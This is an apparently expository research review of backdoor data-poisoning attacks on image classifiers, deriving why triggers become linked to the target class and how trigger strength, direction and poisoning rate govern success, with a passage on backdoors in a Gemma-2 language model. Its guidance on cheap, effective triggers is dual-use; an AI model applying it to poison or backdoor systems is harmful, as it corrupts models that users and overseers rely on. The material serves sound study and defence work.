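# Feature-level accounts of backdoor attacks: why a trigger comes to count as a feature of the target class

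## What a backdoor attack is and what counts as a feature

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine learning model during training so that it gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Otherwise the model behaves normally. In image recognition, where most of the research has been done, a trigger can be a small patch in one corner, a faint overlay across the whole picture, or a real object such as a pair of glasses. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software collection for comparing attacks and defences, sorts 20 attacks by properties such as whether a person can see the trigger and how much of the image it covers.

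The attack dates from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier and a traffic-sign detector, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits them with the first attack of this type. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model or of the other training data. They achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 altered pictures in a face recognition dataset of about 600,000.

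### The attack in one example

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cats and dogs. It has 5,000 training images per class, 50,000 in all, and 1,000 test images per class. An attacker could pick 500 training images at random from the nine classes other than cat, paste a small square into the corner of each, and change their labels to "cat". Someone else would then train a classifier on the whole training set in the usual way. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) uses almost exactly this set-up, with a red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10.

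The 500 altered pictures are the poisoned images, and cat is the target class. The source class is the true class of whatever picture receives the square, such as dog for a photograph of a dog.

The poisoning rate here is 1%, since 500 of the 50,000 training images carry the square. Some papers instead report the poisoned share of a single class, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separates the two measures. In the example, 5,500 images now have the label "cat" and 500 of them are poisoned, so the rate within that class is about 9%. The difference matters when comparing papers. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gives rates per class, so its "6%" is 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. When Turner and colleagues repeated the original attack on CIFAR-10, only 75 poisoned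 images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for it to work.

Pasting a square on a picture of a dog and labelling it "cat" is dirty-label poisoning, because the label contradicts what the picture shows. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the square only on pictures of cats and leaves their labels alone, so a person who inspects the data finds no wrong labels. This attack is harder to carry out, and Turner and colleagues found its simplest form ineffective. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. It worked much better when they distorted the pictures to make their content harder to classify, an early sign that the image under the trigger matters as well as the trigger.

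Two measurements describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. As a formula, it is

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

where f is the trained model, T adds the trigger to an image x, and y is the true class of that image. Genuine cats are left out because a cat with a square that comes out as "cat" tells nobody anything about the square. That leaves 9,000 test images in the example, and if the model puts 8,550 of them in the cat class the rate is 95%.

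Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. A model that answers "cat" to every picture has a perfect attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 10%. Backdoored models score high on both. In one version of the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues trained the network to answer one higher than the true digit when the trigger was present. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, and it missed the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered digits.

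### Layers, representations and the read-out

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds a fixed offset to each result and passes the results through a simple non-linear function:

a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i).

The first list, a_0, holds the pixel values of the image. The entries of every later list are called activations, and each is the output of one neuron. A layer's representation of an image is the vector of all its activations for that image. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training set.

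Many image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, a 784-pixel image passes through two convolutional layers and then a layer of 512 neurons, whose activations go to the final layer.

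That final layer is the read-out. It turns the last representation, r, into one score per class:

score(k) = w_k · r + b_k.

Here w_k is the list of weights for class k, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function converts the ten scores into probabilities, and the model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

It follows that the square can affect the answer only by changing r. Suppose an ordinary dog photograph gets a dog score of 9 and a cat score of 2, a lead of 7 for dog. The square changes the representation from r to r + d. Cat overtakes dog when

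(w_cat − w_dog) · d > 7,

which can happen because the cat score rises, because the dog score falls, or through some of each. The inequality does not settle what the new representation looks like. It might resemble that of a real cat, or it might still be recognisably a dog's with something extra that the read-out counts towards cat.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Explanations of backdoors rely heavily on the word "feature", but researchers use it to mean different things. This problem extends beyond backdoors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the same word can refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. In work on backdoors, "feature" has three main senses.

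The first kind of feature is a property of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns 1 or 0, such as whether the image contains cat ears. On this definition a trigger is a feature like any other, since whether an image contains a red square is also a yes-or-no question. They support this with examples of triggers that nobody planted. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, adding a tennis ball to a picture can push an untampered classifier towards the answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

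A property can be present in the data without affecting any model, so Khaddaj and colleagues also measure a feature's strength. Let g(k) be the average performance of models on images with the feature when exactly k training images contain it. The strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more such training image. They estimated the red square's strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned dataset.

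In the second sense, a feature is a neuron or filter that responds to some pattern. The original experiments used this sense. Gu and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of their backdoored digit networks and identified some that appeared only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic sign network, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active, on average, only when the trigger was present. They strengthened these neurons' responses by multiplying their input weights by up to 100, and retrained the end of the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% without the boost to 30.8% at the strongest setting. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons may have been less specific to the trigger than the averages suggested.

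Neurons often fail to line up with single patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, trace the idea that a concept can be spread over many units back to 1986. This leads to the third sense, in which a feature is a direction in a layer's representation: a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the neurons. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a layer's activation vector is a sum of such directions,

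a(x) = f_1(x) v_1 + f_2(x) v_2 + …,

where v_i is the direction for feature i and f_i(x) is a number for how strongly image x shows that feature.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Cat ears raise both activations by one, which is the direction (1, 1), while the trigger square raises the first by one and lowers the second by one, which is (1, −1). The first activation rises by the same amount in both cases, so an analyst who looked at it alone would miss the trigger. Subtracting the second change from the first does distinguish them, since the result is 0 for ears and 2 for the square.

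The last two senses overlap, because a single neuron is a direction with one non-zero entry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that one neuron or a combination of neurons may represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons and directions as descriptions of the same network at different scales, with no need to choose between them.

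The backdoor direction, which comes up often in this field, is the average, over many images, of the network's representation of the image with the trigger minus its representation without it. This direction is easy to compute, but finding one proves little, because the same calculation gives a direction for any pattern in any network, including one that nobody has poisoned. The calculation also doesn't show whether the network uses the direction.

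Evidence about backdoors draws on all three senses of "feature". Experiments on training data change properties of the images, while studies of trained networks look for neurons or directions. To connect these senses, we can define a feature as a property of the input that the model computes internally and uses in its prediction. Content features are features of what the picture shows, such as fur or the shape of an ear, as opposed to the trigger.

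### The puzzle

A poisoned classifier labels a photograph of a dog "dog". If a small square is added to the corner of the same photograph, the classifier labels it "cat", even though the square changes only a few pixels and the dog is as visible as before.

If the attacker in the example draws evenly from the nine classes, about 56 of the 5,000 training dogs carry the square and the label "cat". The other 4,944 are ordinary dogs with the right label. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies alongside the originals, so the same picture could appear twice in the training set with different labels. In a successful attack, the square still works on pictures outside the training set, and the network still labels ordinary dogs correctly. The network has therefore not become less confident about dogs in general, nor has it just memorised the poisoned pictures one by one, which would leave the square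 with no effect on a new dog.

Two networks could produce this behaviour, one that classifies the picture and one that detects the square, with a final step that lets the second override the first. Gu and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why backdoors are possible. But the attacker cannot add a second network when the user has fixed the design, so a single set of weights has to both classify the picture and detect the square.

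The attacker also cannot count on ordinary pictures keeping their true class at every poisoning rate. In the clean-label experiments of Turner and colleagues, accuracy held up except when every training image of the target class was poisoned. The model then got that entire class wrong when the trigger was absent, because it had come to depend wholly on the trigger for that class. So an explanation has to account for both how the square becomes tied to "cat" and why the look of a dog stays tied to "dog". The common answer is that each becomes tied to the label it best predicts across the training set.

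Four kinds of evidence bear on that answer. Researchers use mathematical models to derive what a simplified network must learn from poisoned data, but the conclusions apply to real networks only as far as the simplifications hold. In training experiments, they change the images, the labels or the number of poisoned examples and record what the resulting model does. This tests causes in the data but does not examine the inside of the network. They also observe where a network's representations of triggered dog images lie relative to those of real dogs and real cats. In interventions, they alter neurons or directions inside a trained model to see whether its answer changes. Joshi and colleagues insist on separating the last two kinds of evidence, because an activation that accompanies a behaviour need not cause it, and an intervention that changes the behaviour supports a causal claim only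 for the conditions tested.

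## The basic account: how training assigns the trigger and the image content to classes

To see why the square becomes tied to "cat" while dogs stay tied to "dog", it helps to count labels. Suppose the attacker takes exactly 50 CIFAR-10 pictures from each of the nine non-target classes. That makes 450 poisoned images, or 0.9% of the training set. Dogs and cats then appear in these combinations:

| What the image contains | Training images | Label |
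|---|---|---|
| Dog, no square | 4,950 | dog |
| Dog with square | 50 | cat |
| Cat, no square | 5,000 | cat |
| Cat with square | 0 | none |

Of the 5,000 images that show dogs, 4,950 (99%) are labeled "dog". All 450 images with the square, which come from the dog class and eight others, are labeled "cat". The rule "cat if there is a square, otherwise whatever the picture shows" therefore fits all 50,000 labels.

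A classifier that cannot detect the square could still fit 99.1% of the labels, but training reduces a loss, not the number of mistakes. The usual loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its label. Suppose the classifier recognises the content of every picture perfectly but cannot detect the square. Its average loss on dog pictures is then lowest when it gives each one a probability of 99% for dog and 1% for cat. The loss is −ln 0.99, about 0.01, for an ordinary dog and −ln 0.01, about 4.6, for a poisoned one. Over all nine classes, the 450 poisoned images account for 82% of the remaining loss. A square detector would remove the loss on both the poisoned and the ordinary images.

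The correlation between the square and the label is what machine learning researchers call spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and counts data poisoning as a deliberate way to create one. The survey calls such a correlation a shortcut when a model relies on it. Models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one, as they are here, because dogs vary in breed, pose and lighting while the square is always the same.

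Most shortcuts can substitute for the content across the whole dataset. In the survey's main example, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can use the water instead of the bird. The square cannot replace the content this way because 99.1% of the training images don't have it. The exception is the extreme case Turner and colleagues tested, in which every image of the target class carried the trigger.

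### What a training step does to the weights

The counts show which rule fits the data, but not that training will find it. For that we need the update to the read-out. After an image with label y, training changes w_k, the weights of class k, by

Δw_k = η (1[k = y] − p_k) r.

Here η is a small step size, p_k is the probability the network gave class k, and 1[k = y] is 1 if k is the label and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the network's error for class k. The update adds a multiple of the representation r to the weights of the label's class and subtracts a multiple of r from the weights of every other class. Larger errors produce larger changes.

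Now write the representation of a triggered dog as c + d, where c is the dog content and d is what the square adds. Early in training the network might give every dog 95% for "dog" and 2% for "cat", with or without the square. Adding up the brackets over one pass through the 5,000 dogs, and treating the probabilities as constant, gives these totals in units of η:

| | Poisoned dogs | Ordinary dogs | Net |
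|---|---|---|---|
| Dog content in the "cat" weights | +49 | −99 | −50 |
| Dog content in the "dog" weights | −47.5 | +247.5 | +200 |
| Square in the "cat" weights | +49 | 0 | +49 |
| Square in the "dog" weights | −47.5 | 0 | −47.5 |

Each poisoned dog image adds both its content and its square to the "cat" weights. It has a much larger effect than an ordinary dog image because its error for "cat" is 0.98, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary image. But there are 99 ordinary dog images for every poisoned one, and together they shift the content back to "dog". They have no effect on the square because they don't contain it.

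Nothing else in training weakens the square's link to "cat" either. On a triggered image, the error for "cat" is 1 − p_cat, which is always positive, and the error for any other class k is −p_k, which is always negative. The resulting changes shrink as the network learns to answer "cat", but they never change sign.

### Why the trigger outvotes the content

The same result follows from a model with only two features. Consider dogs and cats alone, and combine their scores into one number:

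score = a·content + τ·trigger + b.

Content is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and trigger is 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "dog", the source class, and a negative score means "cat". To fit the training labels, the weights must satisfy three conditions:

- ordinary dogs: a + b > 0
- ordinary cats: b < 0
- poisoned dogs: a + τ + b < 0

From the conditions on ordinary pictures, a must be positive, so dog content has to count towards "dog". The condition on poisoned dogs rearranges to

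τ < −(a + b).

As before, the square has to overcome the lead of an ordinary dog picture, which here is a + b. Training can make τ as negative as necessary without changing the score of any ordinary picture, because the score includes τ only when the square is present.

If a = 10, b = −5 and τ = −8, an ordinary dog scores 5, an ordinary cat scores −5, and a dog with the square scores −3, so it is classified as a "cat". A cat with the square would score −13. The dog content still adds 10 points when the square is present, but b and τ together subtract 13. A picture with twice as much dog content would score 7 with the square and still be classified as a "dog", so a trigger that barely meets the condition should fail on the clearest dogs.

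Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, give an informal version of this condition. They set the strength of an image's own class features at 1 and require the combined strength of the trigger and any target-class features already in the image to exceed 1. If the target class is cat, a weaker trigger would therefore be enough for a dog that looks slightly like a cat.

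The inequality limits τ but does not determine where training will stop. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a similar case exactly. They model two classes of normally distributed inputs and train a linear classifier to minimize the squared difference between score and label. Training ends when the product of error and input, which also appears in the softmax update, averages to zero. When the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, their solution has a positive content weight and a negative trigger weight at any poisoning rate below 100% of the source class.

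In a numerical example of their formula, 1% of the source class is poisoned, as with the dogs above, the classifier is 93.3% accurate without poisoning, and the trigger shifts an input by 20 times the normal variation in the trigger's direction. Poisoning lowers the content weight only slightly, from 0.462 to 0.460, and changes the trigger weight from 0 to −0.056. Because the trigger has size 20, adding it to a source-class input lowers the average score by 1.12, from 0.68 to −0.44. The classifier then assigns about 83% of triggered inputs to the target class, while its clean accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

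### Why correct labels give the trigger less to do

In clean-label poisoning, the square appears only on images of cats labeled "cat". The condition on poisoned images is now b + τ < 0. Since b is already negative, the condition doesn't require τ to be nonzero.

There is still some pull on the square, because the softmax error never reaches zero. But if the network already gives a cat image a 98% probability of being "cat", the error is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the mislabelled dog. In the numerical example, τ would have to fall below −5 before an ordinary dog changed class, and the network predicts every training label correctly long before that point.

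This explains why Turner and colleagues had more success when they made the cats harder to recognise. If the model can't classify the content confidently, the error stays large and the square gains more weight. Khaddaj and colleagues compared poisoning with and without such alterations on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Accuracy on triggered images was 42% with the alterations and 72% without them, compared with about 87% on clean images.

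Dirty-label attacks at a ratio of 5% reduced accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 13%, but these results may not be directly comparable with the clean-label ones. The same experiments include a clean-label attack at 10%, which would poison every image in the target class if the ratio referred to the whole training set. The clean-label ratios are therefore probably shares of one class, and if so, the dirty-label attacks had ten times as many poisoned images.

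### What the derivation assumes

The argument so far assumes that the features are additive and fixed before training, so training only sets the read-out weights. In a real network, the earlier layers learn at the same time, and in Seddik and Seddik's analysis this lets a much weaker trigger succeed.

If features are additive, the square adds the same vector d to every picture and leaves the content part c unchanged. The non-linear functions between layers can break this assumption. If the square switched off neurons that respond to dogs, it would remove some of the dog content as well as outweighing the rest.

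Something like this happens in at least one language model. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) examines backdoors in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on a news classification task, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Some features were active on ordinary inputs but collapsed when the trigger was present, which suggests that the backdoor suppressed part of the evidence for the source class.

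### Two meanings of "a feature of the target class"

Researchers sometimes say that a backdoored network treats the trigger as a feature of the target class. This could mean that the trigger feature raises that class's score in the final layer (a read-out association). It could also mean that triggered images have internal representations like those of genuine target-class images (representational overlap). The two-feature model establishes a read-out association but does not show whether the representations overlap.

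Suppose the last representation has three activations, one each for dog features, cat features and the square. An ordinary dog is (1, 0, 0) and an ordinary cat is (0, 1, 0). In one possible network, a dog with the square is (1, 0, 1), and the read-out gives 5 points to "dog" for dog features, 5 to "cat" for cat features and 10 to "cat" for the square. The triggered dog therefore scores 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", even though its representation is closer to the ordinary dog's (distance 1) than to the ordinary cat's (about 1.7).

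In a different network, the earlier layers could respond to the square by turning the dog features off and the cat features on. A dog with the square would then be (0, 1, 0), the same as a cat, and the read-out would need no weight for the square. Both networks output "cat", so attack success rates cannot distinguish them.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the read-out association. The paper calculates the backdoor direction in image classifiers and multiplies it by the weights of the final layer. Up to a scale factor, this gives the average change that the trigger makes to each class score. The change is large and positive for the target class and small for the others.

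The small values are harder to interpret because the average covered pictures from every class. In a ten-class dataset, a drop in the "dog" score that occurred only on dogs would appear only about a tenth as large in the average. The measurement shows that the trigger adds evidence for the target class, but the trigger could also weaken the evidence for the picture's true class.

Some defences depend on the trigger being associated with the target class but separate from its ordinary features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) observes that a target class gets its score from both the trigger and its ordinary features, while other classes get theirs only from ordinary features. Its detector suppresses a suspected class's ordinary features and searches in directions orthogonal to them, where the trigger should lie. The search would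 find less if the trigger instead produced the target class's ordinary features, for example by making the network represent a dog as a cat internally.

### Three versions of the account

Even if the counting argument is right, it leaves open what the network uses as evidence for "cat". The simplest answer is that the trigger is enough by itself. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training favours representations that amplify the trigger because the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. If so, the square should also work on pictures unlike any of the poisoned ones, such as a blank grey image or a picture from a class the attacker never used.

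Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, describe two ways this could happen, which they regard as complementary. The network might learn a trigger signal so strong that it overwhelms the content features, as in the two-feature model. Or it might learn a separate rule that uses only the trigger. Fading the square could help tell these apart. If the content still counts, the images with the clearest dogs should be the first to be classified as "dog" again as the square fades. Under a separate rule, the clarity of the dog should make no difference.

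Another version holds that the trigger and the source content act jointly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest that the network identifies source-class features together with the trigger, and that this combination leads it to the target class. A simple sum cannot express a combination, so the score needs another term:

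score = a·content + τ·trigger + γ·content·trigger + b.

Classifying the poisoned dogs as "cat" now requires τ + γ < −(a + b), so the training labels constrain only the sum of τ and γ. With τ = −8 and γ = 0, the square pushes any picture towards "cat", while with τ = 0 and γ = −8, it does so only when the picture shows a dog. Both settings fit every label in the dog and cat example.

The joint version predicts that the square will fail on a blank image and work less well on content the attacker did not poison. This version is more plausible when all the poisoned images come from one source class. With nine source classes, the network would need to learn nine combinations, when a single square detector would be enough.

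The remaining version is that the network learns to treat the source content as some evidence for the target class. The softmax update gives some reason to expect this, since every poisoned dog image adds dog content to the "cat" weights. The network should then give dog images without the square higher "cat" scores as the number of poisoned dog images grows, and mistake them for cats more often. This could happen whether the trigger acts alone or jointly with the content.

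The update also indicates how large the effect should be. The pushes on dog content in the "cat" weights balance when

50 × (1 − p_cat on poisoned dogs) = 4,950 × p_cat on ordinary dogs.

If the network cannot detect the square, p_cat is 1% for both poisoned and ordinary dogs. Once the network gives poisoned dogs a 98% probability of "cat", p_cat for ordinary dogs drops to about 0.02%. Absorption should therefore fade as the network learns the trigger, and persist mainly when the trigger is too faint or inconsistent to detect reliably.

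The red-square experiment of Khaddaj and colleagues fits this prediction. As the number of poisoned training images increased, the models' outputs moved further towards the target class on triggered images and stayed flat on clean ones. But the experiment covered a narrow range, because each model was trained on about half of the 500 poisoned images, nearly always between 200 and 300. A larger change in that number might still visibly affect the outputs on clean images.

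Overall clean accuracy is a poor test of absorption. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, poisoning leaves overall clean accuracy unchanged to first order because the source class loses as much accuracy as the target class gains. An experiment to test for absorption would have to measure accuracy on the source class separately.

The Gemma study comes closer to doing this because it compares the scores of the source and target classes directly. Across three dirty-label attacks in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, the poisoned weights moved the score gap on clean inputs towards the target by 0.0 to 2.9. A shift of 2.9 multiplies the odds of the target class against the source class by about 18. Absorbed content could cause this shift, but so could a general bias towards the target label.

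## Mathematical models of how a trigger is learned

The two-feature model assumes that a trigger detector already exists and describes only which weights would fit the poisoned labels. It does not explain where the detector comes from, how strong the trigger has to be, how many poisoned images are needed or which patterns are easiest to learn. Several groups have answered these questions for classifiers simple enough to analyse mathematically. Some of the answers seem to contradict each other, mostly because the theories make different assumptions about the clean data or the trigger at test time.

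### Three clusters and one curved neuron

Seddik and Seddik model the training set as three clouds of points. Ordinary source-class inputs (the dogs) scatter around a mean μ, and ordinary target-class inputs (the cats) scatter around −μ. Poisoned dogs scatter around μ + αv and are labeled "cat". The unit vector v is the trigger's pattern, and α is its strength. All three clouds are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction.

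The poisoned cloud contains a fraction π of the source class, so with two classes of equal size, π = 0.01 means that 0.5% of the whole training set carries the trigger.

The classifier is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and a positive output means "dog". Without the middle term this is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term is a single neuron that measures how far the input lies along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and the label, which is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". Once u is fixed, the best values of w, β and c have an exact formula.

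Two numbers describe the geometry:

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

S measures how well the clean classes separate. Accuracy without poisoning is Φ(S), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below S, so S = 1.5 gives the 93.3% accuracy in the earlier numerical example. A trigger of strength α moves an input by αT standard deviations of the data. The results below are for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes.

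### The detector that poisoning switches on

Without poisoned images, β is exactly zero for every choice of u. The two clean clouds are mirror images of each other, so (u·x)² has the same distribution for dogs as for cats and can't help to tell them apart. Poisoned dogs break the symmetry. They lie far out along v and have the label "cat", so a large squared value becomes evidence for "cat". When u points along the trigger (after an adjustment for the data's scatter) and π is small,

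β ≈ −π · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)) · (αT)².

The minus sign means that the neuron pushes the score towards "cat" when it responds strongly. Poisoning has therefore created a trigger detector that the clean model lacks, while the linear term still separates dogs from cats by their content.

Like the two-feature model and the other linear theories below, this model can show a read-out association but not representational overlap.

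### Frozen and learned features

In a very wide network, training can fit the labels while hardly changing the earlier layers, so in effect only the read-out adapts. Theorists call this lazy training. The alternative is feature learning, in which the earlier layers also adapt to the data.

Seddik and Seddik represent lazy training by a linear classifier, with β = 0. They justify this on the grounds that β is proportional to the overlap between u and the trigger. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only 1/√d of the maximum overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random neuron would reach about 1.8% of the maximum. A real network with frozen features has thousands of random neurons rather than one, so the linear classifier is only a stand-in.

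The two kinds of model need very different trigger strengths. In the linear classifier, each poisoned image changes the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to the trigger strength α, and poisoned images make up a fraction π of the source class. The weight is therefore proportional to πα, as long as it is small. Adding the trigger to a test image changes its score by α times that weight, which is proportional to πα². Keeping this change constant requires α to scale as π^(−1/2), so if π falls by a factor of 100, α must rise by a factor of 10.

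The neuron's output on a poisoned image grows with α² instead. Its coefficient β is then proportional to πα², and a triggered test image multiplies β by another α², which gives a change proportional to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore scales as π^(−1/4), so a hundredfold cut in π requires a trigger only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as strong.

For small π, the attack success rates are

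frozen features: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · e/(e + 2)), with e = πα²T²

learned features: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · q/(q + 4)), with q = πα⁴T⁴.

Take S = 1.5, T = 1 and π = 0.01, and suppose the attacker wants a success rate of 0.9. Since Φ(1.282) = 0.9, the fraction e/(e + 2) or q/(q + 4) must equal

κ = 1.5 × (1.5 + 1.282) / 5.5 ≈ 0.759.

With frozen features, e = 2κ/(1 − κ) ≈ 6.29, so α = √(6.29/0.01) ≈ 25.1. With learned features, q = 4κ/(1 − κ) ≈ 12.57, so α = (12.57/0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 5.95. If the attacker poisons 0.01% of the source class, α rises to about 251 with frozen features and 18.8 with learned features.

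At π = 0.01, the small-π formula somewhat underestimates the strength needed with learned features, because it leaves out the noise that the neuron adds by squaring the ordinary scatter of the inputs along with the trigger. In the exact solution, a strength of 5.95 gives a success rate of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes about 7.7. The figure for frozen features hardly changes, so the advantage of learned features in this example is a little over threefold instead of fourfold.

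When S = 1.5 and π is small, neither model can exceed a success rate of about 98.5%, however strong the trigger. Training moves the average score of triggered dogs only as far as −1, the value of their label. The content still affects each score, so a few dogs with unusually strong dog content stay on the "dog" side. The two-feature model predicted the same kind of failure for a trigger that barely outweighs the content, but here it persists for a trigger of any strength.

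Because of the squaring, subtracting the trigger can also change the classification from "dog" to "cat". In the example with strength 5.95, the centre of the dog cloud has a score of about 0.72. Adding the trigger changes the score to −0.48 and subtracting it changes the score to −0.33, both of which mean "cat". A linear classifier would become more confident in "dog" when the trigger was subtracted. Most image classifiers use neurons that set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so they need not behave this way.

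### What the quadratic neuron leaves out

The main limitation of this theory is that Seddik and Seddik choose the feature direction u themselves. They set it to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger, then calculate how the read-out uses it. The π^(−1/4) law therefore describes a network that has already learned the trigger, and the proof does not show that training would learn it.

They checked this numerically in one setting, with S = 1.5 and 10% of the source class poisoned. When they trained u with everything else, it reached 95% of the maximum overlap for a trigger of 4 standard deviations but only 64% for one of 16. Partial overlap can be enough, since they estimate that the neuron matters more than the linear term once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum. At π = 0.1 that threshold is 56%, which the trigger of 16 standard deviations only just passed.

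The evidence from images is also weaker than it first appears, because the main comparison with theory used artificial training points. Seddik and Seddik took pairs of classes from three image datasets, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10, calculated each pair's means and covariance, and drew 10,000 points from normal distributions with those values. The required strengths followed slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2, but this mainly confirms the algebra, because the points satisfied the theory's main assumption by construction.

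In a separate comparison using neural networks, the same network needed a weaker trigger with learned features than with frozen ones at every poison fraction tested. This result supports the direction of the effect, though not necessarily the exponent.

On handwritten 3s and 8s, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic neuron and 15% with the linear model. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% for the quadratic neuron and 85% for the linear model, although under the theory the two should be almost equal. Part of the gap in attack success may therefore come from something other than the trigger detector.

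### Which patterns make cheap triggers

The required trigger strength is proportional to 1/T, so the best direction for a trigger is the one with the largest T. If v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, and the data have standard deviation s along v, then Seddik and Seddik's formula gives T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 1/s². More variation along v therefore makes T smaller and requires a stronger trigger, which contradicts their statement that the best directions are those in which the data already vary a lot.

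In the learned-feature example, the small-π formula gives a required strength of 5.95 × s, which is about 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 24 in one with a standard deviation of 4. The required strength grows with s because a change is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in a direction where ordinary pictures differ widely. Seddik and Seddik put the trigger on the axis of greatest variance in their image tests, which is the direction that requires the strongest trigger.

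Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had already found that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. In their set-up, each training example has a probability ρ of receiving the trigger and the target label, whatever its true class. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as an untampered model's error on clean inputs. Their bounds on these errors depend on how much clean data lies far out in the trigger's direction. When there is less of it, the triggered and clean examples interfere less with each other.

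For normally distributed data and a fixed ρ, the squared length of the best trigger must grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. It has to grow because the standard for success becomes stricter as the untampered model improves. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size along that direction works.

The simulation agrees with the theorem but does not isolate the role of variance. With 100 training points in two dimensions, triggered inputs had the lowest error when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. That axis was also perpendicular to the difference between the class means, so either property could have produced the result. On real images from CIFAR-10, strengthening the trigger by doubling the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised backdoor accuracy from 87% to 99%. The paper also examined trigger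 direction by comparing four published attacks on the same dataset. Three of them changed the low-variance dimensions more, relative to the normal variation there, than the plain corner patch did. This fits the theorem, but the attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that direction caused their success.

### Spare capacity as a condition for backdoors

If clean inputs never vary along some direction, a classifier can learn a second rule that depends on that direction. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a general condition. They consider a family of classifiers, one of which labels all the data correctly, and a learner that may pick any classifier in the family that makes no errors on the training set. The attacker may use only triggers that do not change the true label of ordinary inputs.

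"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" defines memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding a trigger to source-class inputs. If the family can give one such set the target label and still classify ordinary data correctly, the capacity is at least one.

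Suppose all ordinary inputs lie on a horizontal line in a plane, with dogs to the right and cats to the left, and the family contains every straight-line boundary. A trigger that moves inputs upwards creates points that no ordinary input occupies. By tilting the boundary, a classifier can call the raised dogs "cat" and still get every point on the original line right. (The tilt has to be steeper when the trigger is small or the dogs lie far to the right.)

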